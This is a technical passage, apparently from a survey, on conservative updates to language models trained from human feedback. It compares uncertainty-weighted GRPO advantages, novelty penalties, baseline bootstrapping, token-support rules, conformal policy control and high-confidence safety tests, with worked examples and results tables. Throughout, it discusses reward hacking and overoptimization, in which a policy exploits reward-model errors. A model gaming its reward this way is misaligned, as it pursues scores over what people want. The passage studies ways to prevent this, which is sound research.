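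The method is designed for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes the response more or less likely.

One unreliable score can distort the advantages of all the replies in a group. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asked for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gave a suitable reply 8 points and a long, repetitive one 20, and the mean score of the four replies was 9. GRPO therefore gave the long reply an advantage of 1.66 and the suitable one −0.15.

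Their remedy estimates how much of the variance in the group comes from uncertainty, subtracts it to leave a signal variance s², and sets the advantage to

[s²/(s² + noise variance of the response)] · (reward − group mean)/s.

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long reply and 1 for each of the others. The long reply's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, so the method pushes the policy towards it less. But the method still pushes the policy away from the suitable reply, whose advantage falls from −0.15 to about −0.22 because the long reply's unreliable reward of 20 still counts fully towards the group mean.

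This method responds to uncertainty by shrinking the advantage towards zero, which weakens the sample's effect whether its score was high or low. The ensemble rules instead subtract a variance, which can turn a high score into a low one and make training discourage the response.

Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three public datasets with numerical ratings. For each method, they selected the half of the test examples on which it was most confident and measured how much of the variation in those ratings its predictions explained (R², where 1 is perfect). The first column of figures is for a reward model without uncertainty estimates, tested on a random half of the examples.

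| Dataset | Random half | Ordinary ensemble | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The ranges help identify reliable predictions, though the gain over the best earlier method is small on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. The abstract also mentions less reward hacking and better alignment after training, but the experiments measure only reward prediction. Pan and colleagues leave tests of the trained policy to future work. They add that the ranges may become unreliable if the responses shift a lot during training, which is when a conservative update would most need them.

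### Detecting atypical responses

Another option is to measure how unusual a response is, rather than whether several reward models agree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a technique that encourages reinforcement-learning agents to explore. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed one, and the agent gets a bonus where the prediction is poor, because the situation is probably new. The paper turns this bonus into a penalty on responses for which the prediction is poor.

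Their fixed target is the internal state of the reward model at one of its layers. The predictor learns to reproduce it for ordinary responses that the language model writes to training prompts, so it needs no human labels. For a new response, the score is

reward − λ · (squared error of the prediction).

They used this score for best-of-N sampling, drawing up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

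| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, choosing the most typical response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was so unreliable on BigBench-Hard that using it halved the final accuracy.

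These results show that the penalty can help on unfamiliar tasks, but they are weaker evidence that it measures the reward model's error. A detector that favours ordinary responses can improve accuracy because ordinary responses are more often correct or correctly formatted. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty could also rank a correct but unusually original answer that low.

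At the same penalty strength, final accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when the predictor learned the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal state. Making the predictor more powerful also gave slightly worse results, apparently because it could then reproduce the internal states for atypical responses too.

Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over ordinary best-of-N in a simplified linear setting. Their experiments select among finished responses and leave the model's weights unchanged. Training a policy against the penalty would be a harder test, because the policy could learn to produce bad responses that the detector treats as typical.

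### When the lowest reward gives no answer

Taking the lowest reward consistent with the data can fail even when the labels contain no errors. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a setting where each response is either acceptable (reward 1) or not (reward 0). The developer knows a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one. The old model produces enough candidates for a new prompt that at least one is almost certainly acceptable, and the method must pick an acceptable one.

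The pessimistic method keeps every reward function that fits the training labels and makes at least one candidate acceptable. It then gives each candidate the lowest reward any of these functions gives it. This works if, for example, the possible replies have a fixed order and are acceptable up to an unknown cutoff. The earliest candidate must then be acceptable, so its lowest reward is 1.

Now suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B. On every prompt except one, A is acceptable and B may or may not be. On the exceptional prompt, B is acceptable and A may or may not be. The developer doesn't know which prompt is the exception. For a new prompt, one consistent reward function gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and another does the reverse. Each reply's lowest reward is 0, so the method has no basis for choosing between them.

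Yet a good rule is to choose A unless the training data have shown that A is unacceptable on this prompt. If the exceptional prompt makes up 1% of use, the chance that it is missing from 1,000 training prompts is about 0.004%. If it is much rarer, mistakes on it hardly matter.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a tournament can succeed in such cases. The method learns from pairs in which only one reply is acceptable to pick that reply. It then compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If it judges every mixed pair correctly, each acceptable reply beats all the unacceptable ones. An unacceptable reply can then beat only other unacceptable replies, so it has fewer wins than any acceptable one.

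The example counts against taking a separate minimum for each response, as the worst-case ensemble rule does. No function in the set makes both replies unacceptable, but separate minimums combine the lowest rewards from different functions. Zhu and colleagues instead average the policy's reward across prompts, then take one minimum over the functions. This would work here because any single function makes the policy "always choose A" wrong on at most one prompt. If no prompt makes up more than 1% of use, the policy's lowest possible average is at least 99%.

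The failure is also a lack of improvement rather than a regression. When both replies score 0, a developer can keep the old model's choice and be no worse off. Hanneke and colleagues go further and require an acceptable reply with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

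## Can the new model keep the old behaviour where data are missing?

A new model can keep the old behaviour where data are missing if its developers can tell which choices the data cover. In small environments, they can count how often each choice appears, and Laroche and colleagues prove that copying the old policy on rarely tried choices limits how much performance can drop. For open-ended text, a 2025 method estimates coverage one token at a time. But it steers the model away from uncovered choices instead of keeping the old model's probabilities for them, so it protects against overoptimization better than against regressions.

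### Copying the old policy below a threshold

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, applies to tasks with a limited number of situations, called states, and a limited number of actions in each. The method counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with counts above the threshold.

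Suppose the state is a prompt and the actions are three replies. The old policy gives A 50%, B 30% and C 20%. Labellers have approved A in 32 of 40 trials, B in 15 of 25 and C in 2 of 2. A method that chooses the reply with the highest approval rate would always give C. With a threshold of 10 trials, baseline bootstrapping keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to A, which has a higher approval rate than B.

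In tasks with several steps, the value of an action also depends on what the policy does afterwards. The method therefore re-estimates the values after each change to the policy until the policy stops changing.

### What the guarantee requires

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is no more than ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = [4V/(1 − γ)] · √((2/m) · log(2SA · 2^S/δ)) − estimated gain.

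Here m is the threshold, S the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible total reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is below 1. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy looks than the old one according to the data.

An earlier theorem gave a similar guarantee only if every action in every state had been observed often enough. Baseline bootstrapping requires this only for the actions whose probabilities it changes. The proof treats each stretch in which the new policy copies the old one as a single step. Because the old policy produced the data, the data show how such stretches usually turn out, even when they include actions observed only once or twice.

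This argument fails if another policy produced the data, as is common with preference datasets that contain responses from several models. The method also needs the old policy's probabilities, which a developer who has the old language model can compute. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for cases where the developer must estimate these probabilities from the data.

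The bound is very loose. In a task with 25 states, 4 actions, a maximum total reward of 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 20 makes the first term of ζ about 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million observations per action. In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment.

The required count grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, because of the term 2^S. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to logarithmic growth without changing the algorithm. Its proof replaces each action that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) still describes the counts needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitively large.

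The guarantee is only relative to the old policy, so Galesloot and colleagues add a "shield". It uses the data to estimate the highest plausible chance that an action leads to an unsafe state, and rules out the action if that chance is too high. On four benchmarks, the shield prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. But it requires a list of the unsafe states and knowledge of which states can follow which.

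### Softer versions of the rule

Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. If labellers had rejected C both times, the original rule would keep it at 20%, while the variant would drop it to zero and always give A. The variant has no guarantee and doesn't meet the definition of a conservative update, because two rejections are enough to remove a reply the old model gave 20% of the time.

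A count of 9 and a count of 11 are nearly the same evidence, but a threshold of 10 treats them very differently. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for each state:

Σ over actions of (error of the action) · |new probability − old probability| ≤ budget.

The error is proportional to one over the square root of the count. Leaving out constants, it is 0.16 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.71 for C. Each unit of probability moved from B to A therefore counts as 0.36 towards the limit, and each unit moved from B to C counts as 0.91. A limit of 0.1 allows 28 percentage points to move from B to A, but only 11 from B to C.

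*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) describes another option, R-MIN. It gives every rarely tried action the lowest possible value, so the policy avoids such actions wherever it has a well-tested alternative. The table shows what each rule does with the three replies if labellers approved C both times and if they rejected it both times.

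| Rule | A, B and C if C was approved twice | A, B and C if C was rejected twice |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| Trust the averages | 0%, 0%, 100% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Baseline bootstrapping | 80%, 0%, 20% | 80%, 0%, 20% |
| Lower but never raise | 80%, 0%, 20% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Soft version, budget 0.1 | 78%, 2%, 20% | 62%, 30%, 8% |
| Lowest value (R-MIN) | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

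Only baseline bootstrapping leaves C unchanged in both cases.

Nadjahi and colleagues presented the soft version as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues found that one of its two proofs relies on a false assumption. The assumption limits how much more uncertain the next step can be, on average, than the current one. If an action leads to one of n end states with equal probability, its visits are divided among them, so the uncertainty at each end state is about √n times that of the action. With a discount factor of 0.95, even two end states violate the assumption.

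Scholl and colleagues restore a guarantee by requiring the new policy to look at least as good as the old one in every state, judged by the average rewards that followed each action in the data. They also found that useful bounds require huge amounts of data. The faulty assumption isn't needed if a whole response counts as one action, because there is no next step whose uncertainty could matter.

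### Tests on grids, random problems and a helicopter

Laroche and colleagues first tested their method on a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner, but only 75% of its moves go in the intended direction. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated a dataset with the old policy, trained a new policy on it, measured the new policy's true performance, and repeated this 100,000 times. They reported the average across all runs and the average of the worst 1%.

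Training without a safeguard improved on the old policy on average, but it often produced very bad policies, sometimes even from large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and a lucky result made a poor action look good. Baseline bootstrapping was nearly always safe, even in the worst 1% of runs. The exceptions combined a low threshold with datasets of only ten trips through the grid. With a threshold of 20, it was safe and still came close to the best possible policy on large datasets.

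A rival method subtracted a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions, much like the uncertainty penalties for reward models. It did as well on average but failed badly in some runs on small datasets. It was also hard to tune. A penalty weight of 0.003 worked well, but at 0.002 the method behaved like training without a safeguard, and at 0.004 the agent stayed where data were plentiful and ignored the goal.

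The variant that may lower but not raise the probability of rare actions did slightly better than the original rule, even in the worst runs, probably because the old policy was better than chance and so the actions it rarely took tended to be bad. When the researchers collected the data with a random policy instead, the original rule did slightly better. Both versions still beat the other methods on this data, but they were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or lower and the data came from 20 runs or fewer.

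The value of caution depended on how good the old policy was. Laroche and colleagues compared a weak old policy with a strong one on randomly generated problems with 50 states. Almost any change improved the weak policy, and baseline bootstrapping was too cautious on small datasets. With the strong policy, only the two versions of baseline bootstrapping avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs. A capable chat model about to receive a small update is more like the strong policy. Nadjahi and colleagues later found that their soft version did better than both earlier versions on such problems, on average and in the worst runs.

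The last test used a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, so the researchers had to replace exact counts with pseudo-counts. Each recorded example of the same action added at most 1 to the count, and added less the further its state was from the current one. A neural network trained on 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps without a safeguard did worse than the old policy on average, and the worst tenth of its runs received the lowest possible score. With pseudo-counts and a threshold of at least 8, the new policy beat the old one both on average and in the worst tenth of runs. This result is only experimental, because the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks. The result also depended on a simple measure of distance between physical states, and no equally simple measure exists for the meanings of texts.

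### Moving the boundary to tokens

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each token would have been in the preference data, instead of counting. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization, first learns the data's next-token distribution, d(token | text so far).

Dai and colleagues give the reward model its usual scoring layer but also keep the language model's original last layer, which predicts the next token. They train the whole network to minimise

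preference loss − 0.01 · average log d(token | text so far),

where the average runs over the tokens of the responses in the preference data. The network then provides both a reward for a finished response and a probability for each token in it. The extra layer adds almost no computing cost, and the reward predictions were about as accurate as those of an ordinary reward model.

The policy is then trained with PPO, in which a separate network called the critic predicts the final reward from the text so far. Dai and colleagues change what the critic learns:

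value of a token = the usual estimate if d(token | text so far) > 0, and the lowest possible value otherwise.

This rule is R-MIN with a learned probability in place of a count. Suppose two supported tokens lead to average rewards of 2 and 1, while an unsupported token leads to responses that the reward model scores at 6. Ordinary PPO would learn to write the unsupported token. Under the new rule, the critic learns that this token is the worst option, so training makes it less likely. The critic also learns lower values for earlier tokens that tend to lead to unsupported ones.

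Language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so the rule taken literally would count every token as supported. Dai and colleagues instead treat a token as unsupported if its predicted probability is 0.0001 or less, and they set its value to −15. Cutoffs from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 worked well. Learning was slower with a cutoff of 0.001, perhaps because it excluded acceptable tokens, and with 0.0000001, perhaps because it allowed too many unacceptable ones. In tests where the lowest reward was −10, setting the value of unsupported tokens anywhere from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

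### What the theorem promises

Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values and a support that actually contains zeros, each update produces a policy that uses only supported tokens. Further updates then keep raising the policy's expected reward until it is the best such policy. The rule doesn't lower the values of supported tokens, whereas a KL penalty or an ensemble can also lower the score of a good, familiar response.

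The reward in this theorem is the reward model's score. The proof doesn't account for the number of comparisons or the probability of error, so it can't show that people will find the new policy at least as good as the old one. If the reward model is wrong about supported responses, the method will find the policy that best exploits the mistake. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a well-trained reward model.

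A response can also be rare in the data even when every token has support. If a response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, it passes the test at every step, but the whole response has a probability of 10^−200. The method therefore doesn't limit the coverage coefficient, and a sequence of familiar tokens can still express a claim that nobody has judged.

### Whether token support predicts errors

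Dai and colleagues tested whether rewards are less reliable for responses that contain unsupported tokens. They collected responses that a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the original model's response to the same prompt. They then checked how often the reward model preferred the same response as a larger "gold" model, which stood in for people. The two models agreed on 75.91% of pairs when the new response was supported, which is close to the reward model's accuracy on its normal test set. When the new response contained an unsupported token, they agreed on only 58.10%, where guessing would give 50%.

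These figures come from the run with the largest gap. In two repetitions with other random seeds, the accuracies were 71.56% against 62.25% in one and 74.81% against 59.01% in the other. The gap has the same direction in all three runs, but its size ranges from 9 to 18 points.

The unsupported token may not cause the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, and later responses had also been under more pressure to exploit the reward model. Longer responses are also more likely to include a rare token, and ordinary PPO pushed responses towards the maximum length in this experiment. Token support is therefore a useful warning sign, but the measurement doesn't separate its effect from those of length and training stage.

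### Results against KL penalties and ensembles

For the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons. Dai and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on these labels and used them to train Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model from 2023. They compared their method with PPO alone, PPO with a KL penalty, PPO with a cap on the reward, and two ensembles of four reward models, one that used the lowest score and one that applied a variance penalty.

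With most of the other methods, the reward model's score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. Behavior-supported policy optimization raised both scores throughout training at all three sizes and reached the highest gold scores. It also kept the number of unsupported tokens per response low, while that number rose sharply as the other methods overoptimized.

The researchers also tried several weights for the KL penalty. With the penalty, the gold score began to fall at a smaller KL divergence than with the new method, so the new method could move further from the old model without overoptimizing. This fits their argument that the responses near the old model are not the same as those the reward model can score accurately, so a KL penalty discourages distant responses even when the data cover them.

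The advantage held with 15% label noise and on a different dataset of 20,000 comparisons. To check the result without the gold model, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o judge the resulting policies. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat the original model's.

| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
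|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Behavior-supported policy optimization | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only the new method was still improving in the second half of training. In a direct comparison at the end, it beat the ensemble 56.8% of the time. This test did not include a KL penalty, which is the more common safeguard, and GPT-4o again judged the outputs instead of people.

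The new method also did much better than DPO, which won 26% of comparisons against it, or 30% with the added supervised term. But both versions of DPO learn only from the fixed preference data, while PPO also learns from new responses scored by the reward model, so we can't attribute the difference to the support rule alone.

### Copying and avoiding

Baseline bootstrapping protects against regressions by keeping the old behaviour where data are missing, including good behaviour that nobody thought to test. Behavior-supported policy optimization has no such rule. If a useful behaviour of the old model never appears in the preference data, the method may treat it as unsupported and train the new model to drop it.

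Suppose the old model ends medical answers with advice on when to see a doctor, but the preference data contain only short answers without it. Baseline bootstrapping would find few or no examples of the advice and keep its old probability. Under the token rule, the first words of the advice could fall below the cutoff and receive the lowest value. The algorithm can also include a KL penalty to resist this change, but that brings back the problem of choosing the penalty's weight.

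The difference is larger on unfamiliar prompts. Baseline bootstrapping leaves the old policy unchanged on a prompt with no judgements. Dai and colleagues warn that their reward model may not be able to judge any response to such a prompt reliably. The learned distribution still assigns probabilities to these responses, because it comes from a language model that can continue almost any text. After training only on comparisons about cooking, it may therefore count ordinary answers about tax law as supported. The experiments measured reward and win rates, but not whether the model got worse at tasks the feedback didn't cover.

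Avoiding unsupported choices has an advantage over copying when the old behaviour is poor, because the token rule can remove rare faults that copying would preserve. It is also easier to train, because it only requires changing the critic's target.

No published work appears to apply the copying rule directly to a language model. *Conformal Policy Control* has a similar aim, since it treats fine-tuning and preference training as ways to improve on a safe reference policy. However, it limits probability ratios instead of copying the old probabilities where counts are low.

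A direct way to keep the old behaviour could be to run both the old and new models. At each step, this method would copy the old model's probabilities for uncovered tokens and use the new model to split the remaining probability among the covered ones. It would need both models because training also shifts the new model's probabilities for uncovered tokens.

A model that combines the new policy with the old one where data are missing might rarely use what it had learned. Suppose tokens not covered by the data have a combined probability of 1% at each step under the old model. The combined model would then write at least one of them in 87% of 200-token responses. After that, an exact count would find no data for the text so far, so the model would follow the old policy for the rest of the response. It would avoid most regressions, but it would also lose much of the improvement unless developers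 could recognise when text that differs slightly from the data is still covered.

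## Can the data themselves say how much change is safe?

A developer can use data to set the limit on change after deciding how much harm is acceptable and obtaining labels that show which of the old model's responses were harmful. The permitted change is the largest one whose estimated harm, plus a margin for the limited sample, stays within that tolerance. With few labels, the margin is large and the permitted change is small.

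Most of the methods described so far have a setting that developers choose by trial and error, such as the penalty weight β or the threshold count in baseline bootstrapping. None of these settings corresponds to a rate of harm. A developer who wants false claims in at most 5% of answers has to train with one value, label a sample of the new model's answers, and try again if too many are false. Each attempt uses up scarce judgements. Choosing the passing setting that allows the most change also tends to favour one whose sample happened to contain unusually few false claims.

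### Turning a tolerance into a setting

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing a setting directly from a risk tolerance. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses it to decide when a small model should pass a multiple-choice question to a larger one. The small model scores each answer. If its top answer leads by more than a margin λ, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, the larger model chooses among the answers within λ of the top score.

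An error here means that the larger model would have been right but the small model's shortlist left out the correct answer. Raising λ lengthens the shortlist, so it can only reduce these errors. Let R(λ) be the average loss on n labelled questions, B the largest possible loss and α the tolerance. The method picks the smallest λ for which

[n/(n + 1)] · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next, unseen question. With B = 1, it uses up 9 percentage points of the tolerance when there are 10 labelled questions, but only a quarter of a point when there are 400. If new questions resemble the labelled ones, the expected loss is then at most α.

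On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 nano alone answered 55.9% of questions correctly and GPT-4.1 alone answered 83.3%. Overman and Bayati used 400 questions for calibration and allowed accuracy to fall up to 10 points below GPT-4.1's. Their system combining the two models scored 76.6% and used GPT-4.1 for 62% of questions.

This rule requires a setting that never increases harm when made stricter. Limits on how far a policy may move from the old model don't always meet this requirement, because if the new model has improved, a policy closer to the old one can be more harmful.

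### Estimating the new model's harm from old responses

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues adapt the idea to policies in *Conformal Policy Control*. Their method needs an old model whose harm is already within the tolerance, a new model trained in any way, and a set of the old model's responses held out from training. Each response needs its own harm label. Pairwise preferences are not enough, because both responses in a pair can be harmful.

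For each labelled response, the developer computes the ratio ρ of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. Averaging the harm labels with these ratios as weights gives an estimate of the new model's harm before anyone uses it. The estimate is poor if a few responses have very large ratios, so the method caps them. For a ratio limit c, it defines the policy

π_c(y|x) = min(π(y|x), c · π_ref(y|x)) / ψ(x),

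where ψ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very large c leaves the new model unchanged. If c is below every ratio, the minimum is always c · π_ref, and rescaling gives back the old model exactly.

The remaining task is to choose c. The method estimates the harm of π_c at each limit, starting with the smallest, and chooses the last limit before the estimate first exceeds α. If the estimate exceeds α even at the smallest limit, the method keeps the old model.

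As in conformal risk control, the estimate includes an imaginary future response with the largest possible loss. This response also gets the largest weight that π_c could give it, which the developer estimates from fresh, unlabelled samples of the new model. If those samples include ratios of at least c, and all the labelled responses answer the same prompt, ψ cancels and the estimated harm is

[Σ min(ρᵢ, c) · ℓᵢ + c] / [Σ min(ρᵢ, c) + c],

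where ℓᵢ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one.

### An example with ten labels

Suppose labellers have judged ten of the old model's replies to one prompt. The replies' ratios are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the new model is more likely than the old one to give the last two. Some of the new model's own replies have ratios above 5. The developer tolerates harm in 30% of replies, which is unrealistically high but suits an example with so few replies.

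The table shows the estimated harm at several limits in three cases: all ten replies are harmless, one reply that the new model disfavours is harmful, or the reply that it favours most is harmful.

| Ratio limit c | No harmful reply | Harmful reply has ratio 0.25 | Harmful reply has ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 15.6% | 25.0% |
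| 2 | 18.2% | 20.5% | 36.4% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 25.0% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 30.4% | 50.0% |

On a finer grid, the highest permitted limit is about 4.3 with no harmful reply, 3.9 with a harmful reply that the new model disfavours, and 1.4 with one that it favours. After rescaling, the favoured harmful reply becomes about 1.8 times as likely as under the old model, instead of 3 times.

The harmless response with a ratio of 2 is also held to 1.8 because the same limit applies to every response. Harm from one response therefore restricts improvement in all the others. Baseline bootstrapping instead treats each action separately.

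The middle case also shows why the direction of the search matters. The estimate falls from 18.2% to 15.0% before it rises, because a slightly higher limit lets the new model make the harmful reply less likely. When estimates go up and down, a search for the largest limit that looks safe could skip over unsafe limits and choose one whose estimate is low by chance.

### Drawing responses within the limit

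The system enforces the limit when it answers, without retraining either model. It draws a response from the new model and accepts it with probability min(1, c/ρ). If it rejects the response, it draws another. With c = 1.36, it always accepts a response with a ratio of 1 and accepts one with a ratio of 3 about 45% of the time. This procedure is called rejection sampling, and the responses it accepts are distributed exactly according to π_c.

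A developer can change the tolerance later and reuse the same two models. But each response requires probabilities from both models, and rejections can waste a lot of computation. If c is 4 and most of the new model's responses have ratios near 1,000, the system accepts only about one in 250. When the limit is this strict, drawing from the old model and accepting with probability min(1, ρ/c) usually takes less computation.

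### What the guarantee assumes

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the limited policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε measures stability as the average relative change in the chosen limit when one labelled example replaces another. With B = 1 and an ε of 0.1, a tolerance of 20% becomes a guarantee of 28%. In the example, changing the label of the reply with a ratio of 3 moves the limit from 4.3 to 1.4, a relative change of more than 200%. If changes of that size were typical, the bound would be useless because it would exceed 100%.

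The proof also needs four conditions:

- the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the labelled ones;
- the loss has a known upper limit;
- the old model's true average loss is within the tolerance;
- each model gives some probability to every response that the other can produce.

A developer can easily meet the third condition by raising α until the old model qualifies, but this weakens the guarantee. The first condition is harder to maintain after release. If users start asking about new subjects, the developer has to calibrate again or accept that the guarantee may be off by an unknown amount.

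The theorem covers the exact weights, but in practice Prinster and colleagues make further approximations. After several rounds of updates, exact weights would require a sum over every order in which the data could have arrived, so they treat all past policies as one mixture. They also take the largest weight from a sample, though a larger one may exist outside it.

Even with exact weights, the guarantee holds only on average, not for each prompt. A policy with an average harm rate of 5% could be harmful 1% of the time on nine-tenths of prompts and 41% of the time on the rest. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a limit that is too loose.

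### What the experiments tested

The test closest to ordinary use of a language model filtered claims from a model's answers instead of limiting a policy. Prinster and colleagues took GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The researchers removed claims whose confidence scores fell below a threshold, aiming to keep the share of false claims among the rest within a tolerance.

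They chose the threshold with a generalised form of conformal risk control that searches from the strictest threshold towards looser ones. Standard risk control doesn't apply directly, because a stricter threshold can raise the share of false claims. If an answer has three claims and one is false, removing only a true claim raises the share from 33% to 50%.

The researchers tried 20 tolerances from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. At each tolerance, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, and often many more. These results are good evidence that the search procedure works as a filter on finished answers, but they don't show whether a ratio limit makes an updated language model safe.

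The other two main experiments did limit policies. In the first, a statistical model chose which records to learn from next, and the policy was its rule for choosing them. The datasets described robot arms, aircraft wing sections and medical spending. The researchers marked some unusual records as forbidden, started the model with 48 records and let it choose 10 more. Conformal policy control held the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell. In some cases, the final error was lower than without the limit.

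In the last experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Certain pairs of neighbouring tokens made a sequence invalid. DPO trained the model over 20 rounds to prefer sequences with higher scores. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. The limit let the researchers control this rate through α, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

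A tolerance above 60% makes sense when an invalid proposal only wastes a test, but not when a response could injure someone. Prinster and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a tolerance of 40%. Their method stayed well below that rate at all three optimiser settings, while the optimiser alone exceeded it. None of these tests applied the method to a policy that writes open-ended answers to people.

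*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. The method uses labelled samples from the original language model to change which complete answers it gives. Another model estimates the chance that each claim is correct, given the claims before it. The method multiplies these estimates and samples only answers whose product is above a calibrated cutoff. On biographies and mathematics problems, the rate of factual answers stayed close to the target, and the answers were more useful than those left after deleting doubtful claims.

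Its fallback is to abstain, which counts as factual. That suits a system that must avoid false claims, but abstaining is not a conservative update if the old model answered well. The fallback also affects how many labelled prompts the method needs. If the method gives abstention a starting probability b, the allowance for the unseen case in the idealised version is 1/[b(n + 1)]. With b = 5% and 500 labelled prompts, this allowance uses 4 percentage points of the tolerance, compared with 0.2 under standard risk control.

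### A final test that can reject the update

Another approach trains the new model first and then tests whether to accept it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) start with separate preference labels for which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. They fit a reward model to the helpfulness labels and a cost model to the harm labels, so that a gain in helpfulness can't hide an increase in harm.

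They split the prompts into a training set and a test set. Training maximises helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below a threshold τ. This margin is larger than the one in the final test because training checks the cost many times on the same data, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

The new model then answers m held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The update passes if

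average cost + t · s/√m ≤ τ,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a 10% chance of error and a large sample, t is about 1.28. Suppose the average cost is −0.3, s is 5 and τ is 0. With 4,000 responses, the upper estimate is −0.2 and the update passes. With 100, it is about 0.35 and the same update fails.

If the update fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the old model. The guarantee is that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. Since "No Solution Found" counts as safe, the guarantee can hold even if no update succeeds. Like the guarantee for conformal policy control, it assumes that the prompts stay the same in use. But it limits the chance of accepting a bad model, whereas the one for conformal policy control limits the average harm.

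Chittepu and colleagues tested the failure rate in 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, 1,000 training examples per run and δ = 10%. All 30 models passed the safety test, so the runs never used the fallback. None of the models was unsafe on a larger held-out set. If the runs were independent, this result would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which barely supports the promised 10%.

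Another experiment compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a cost limit but no final test. It used Llama-3.2-3B, 4,000 prompts for the safety test, and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, with a single run at each. The new method met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

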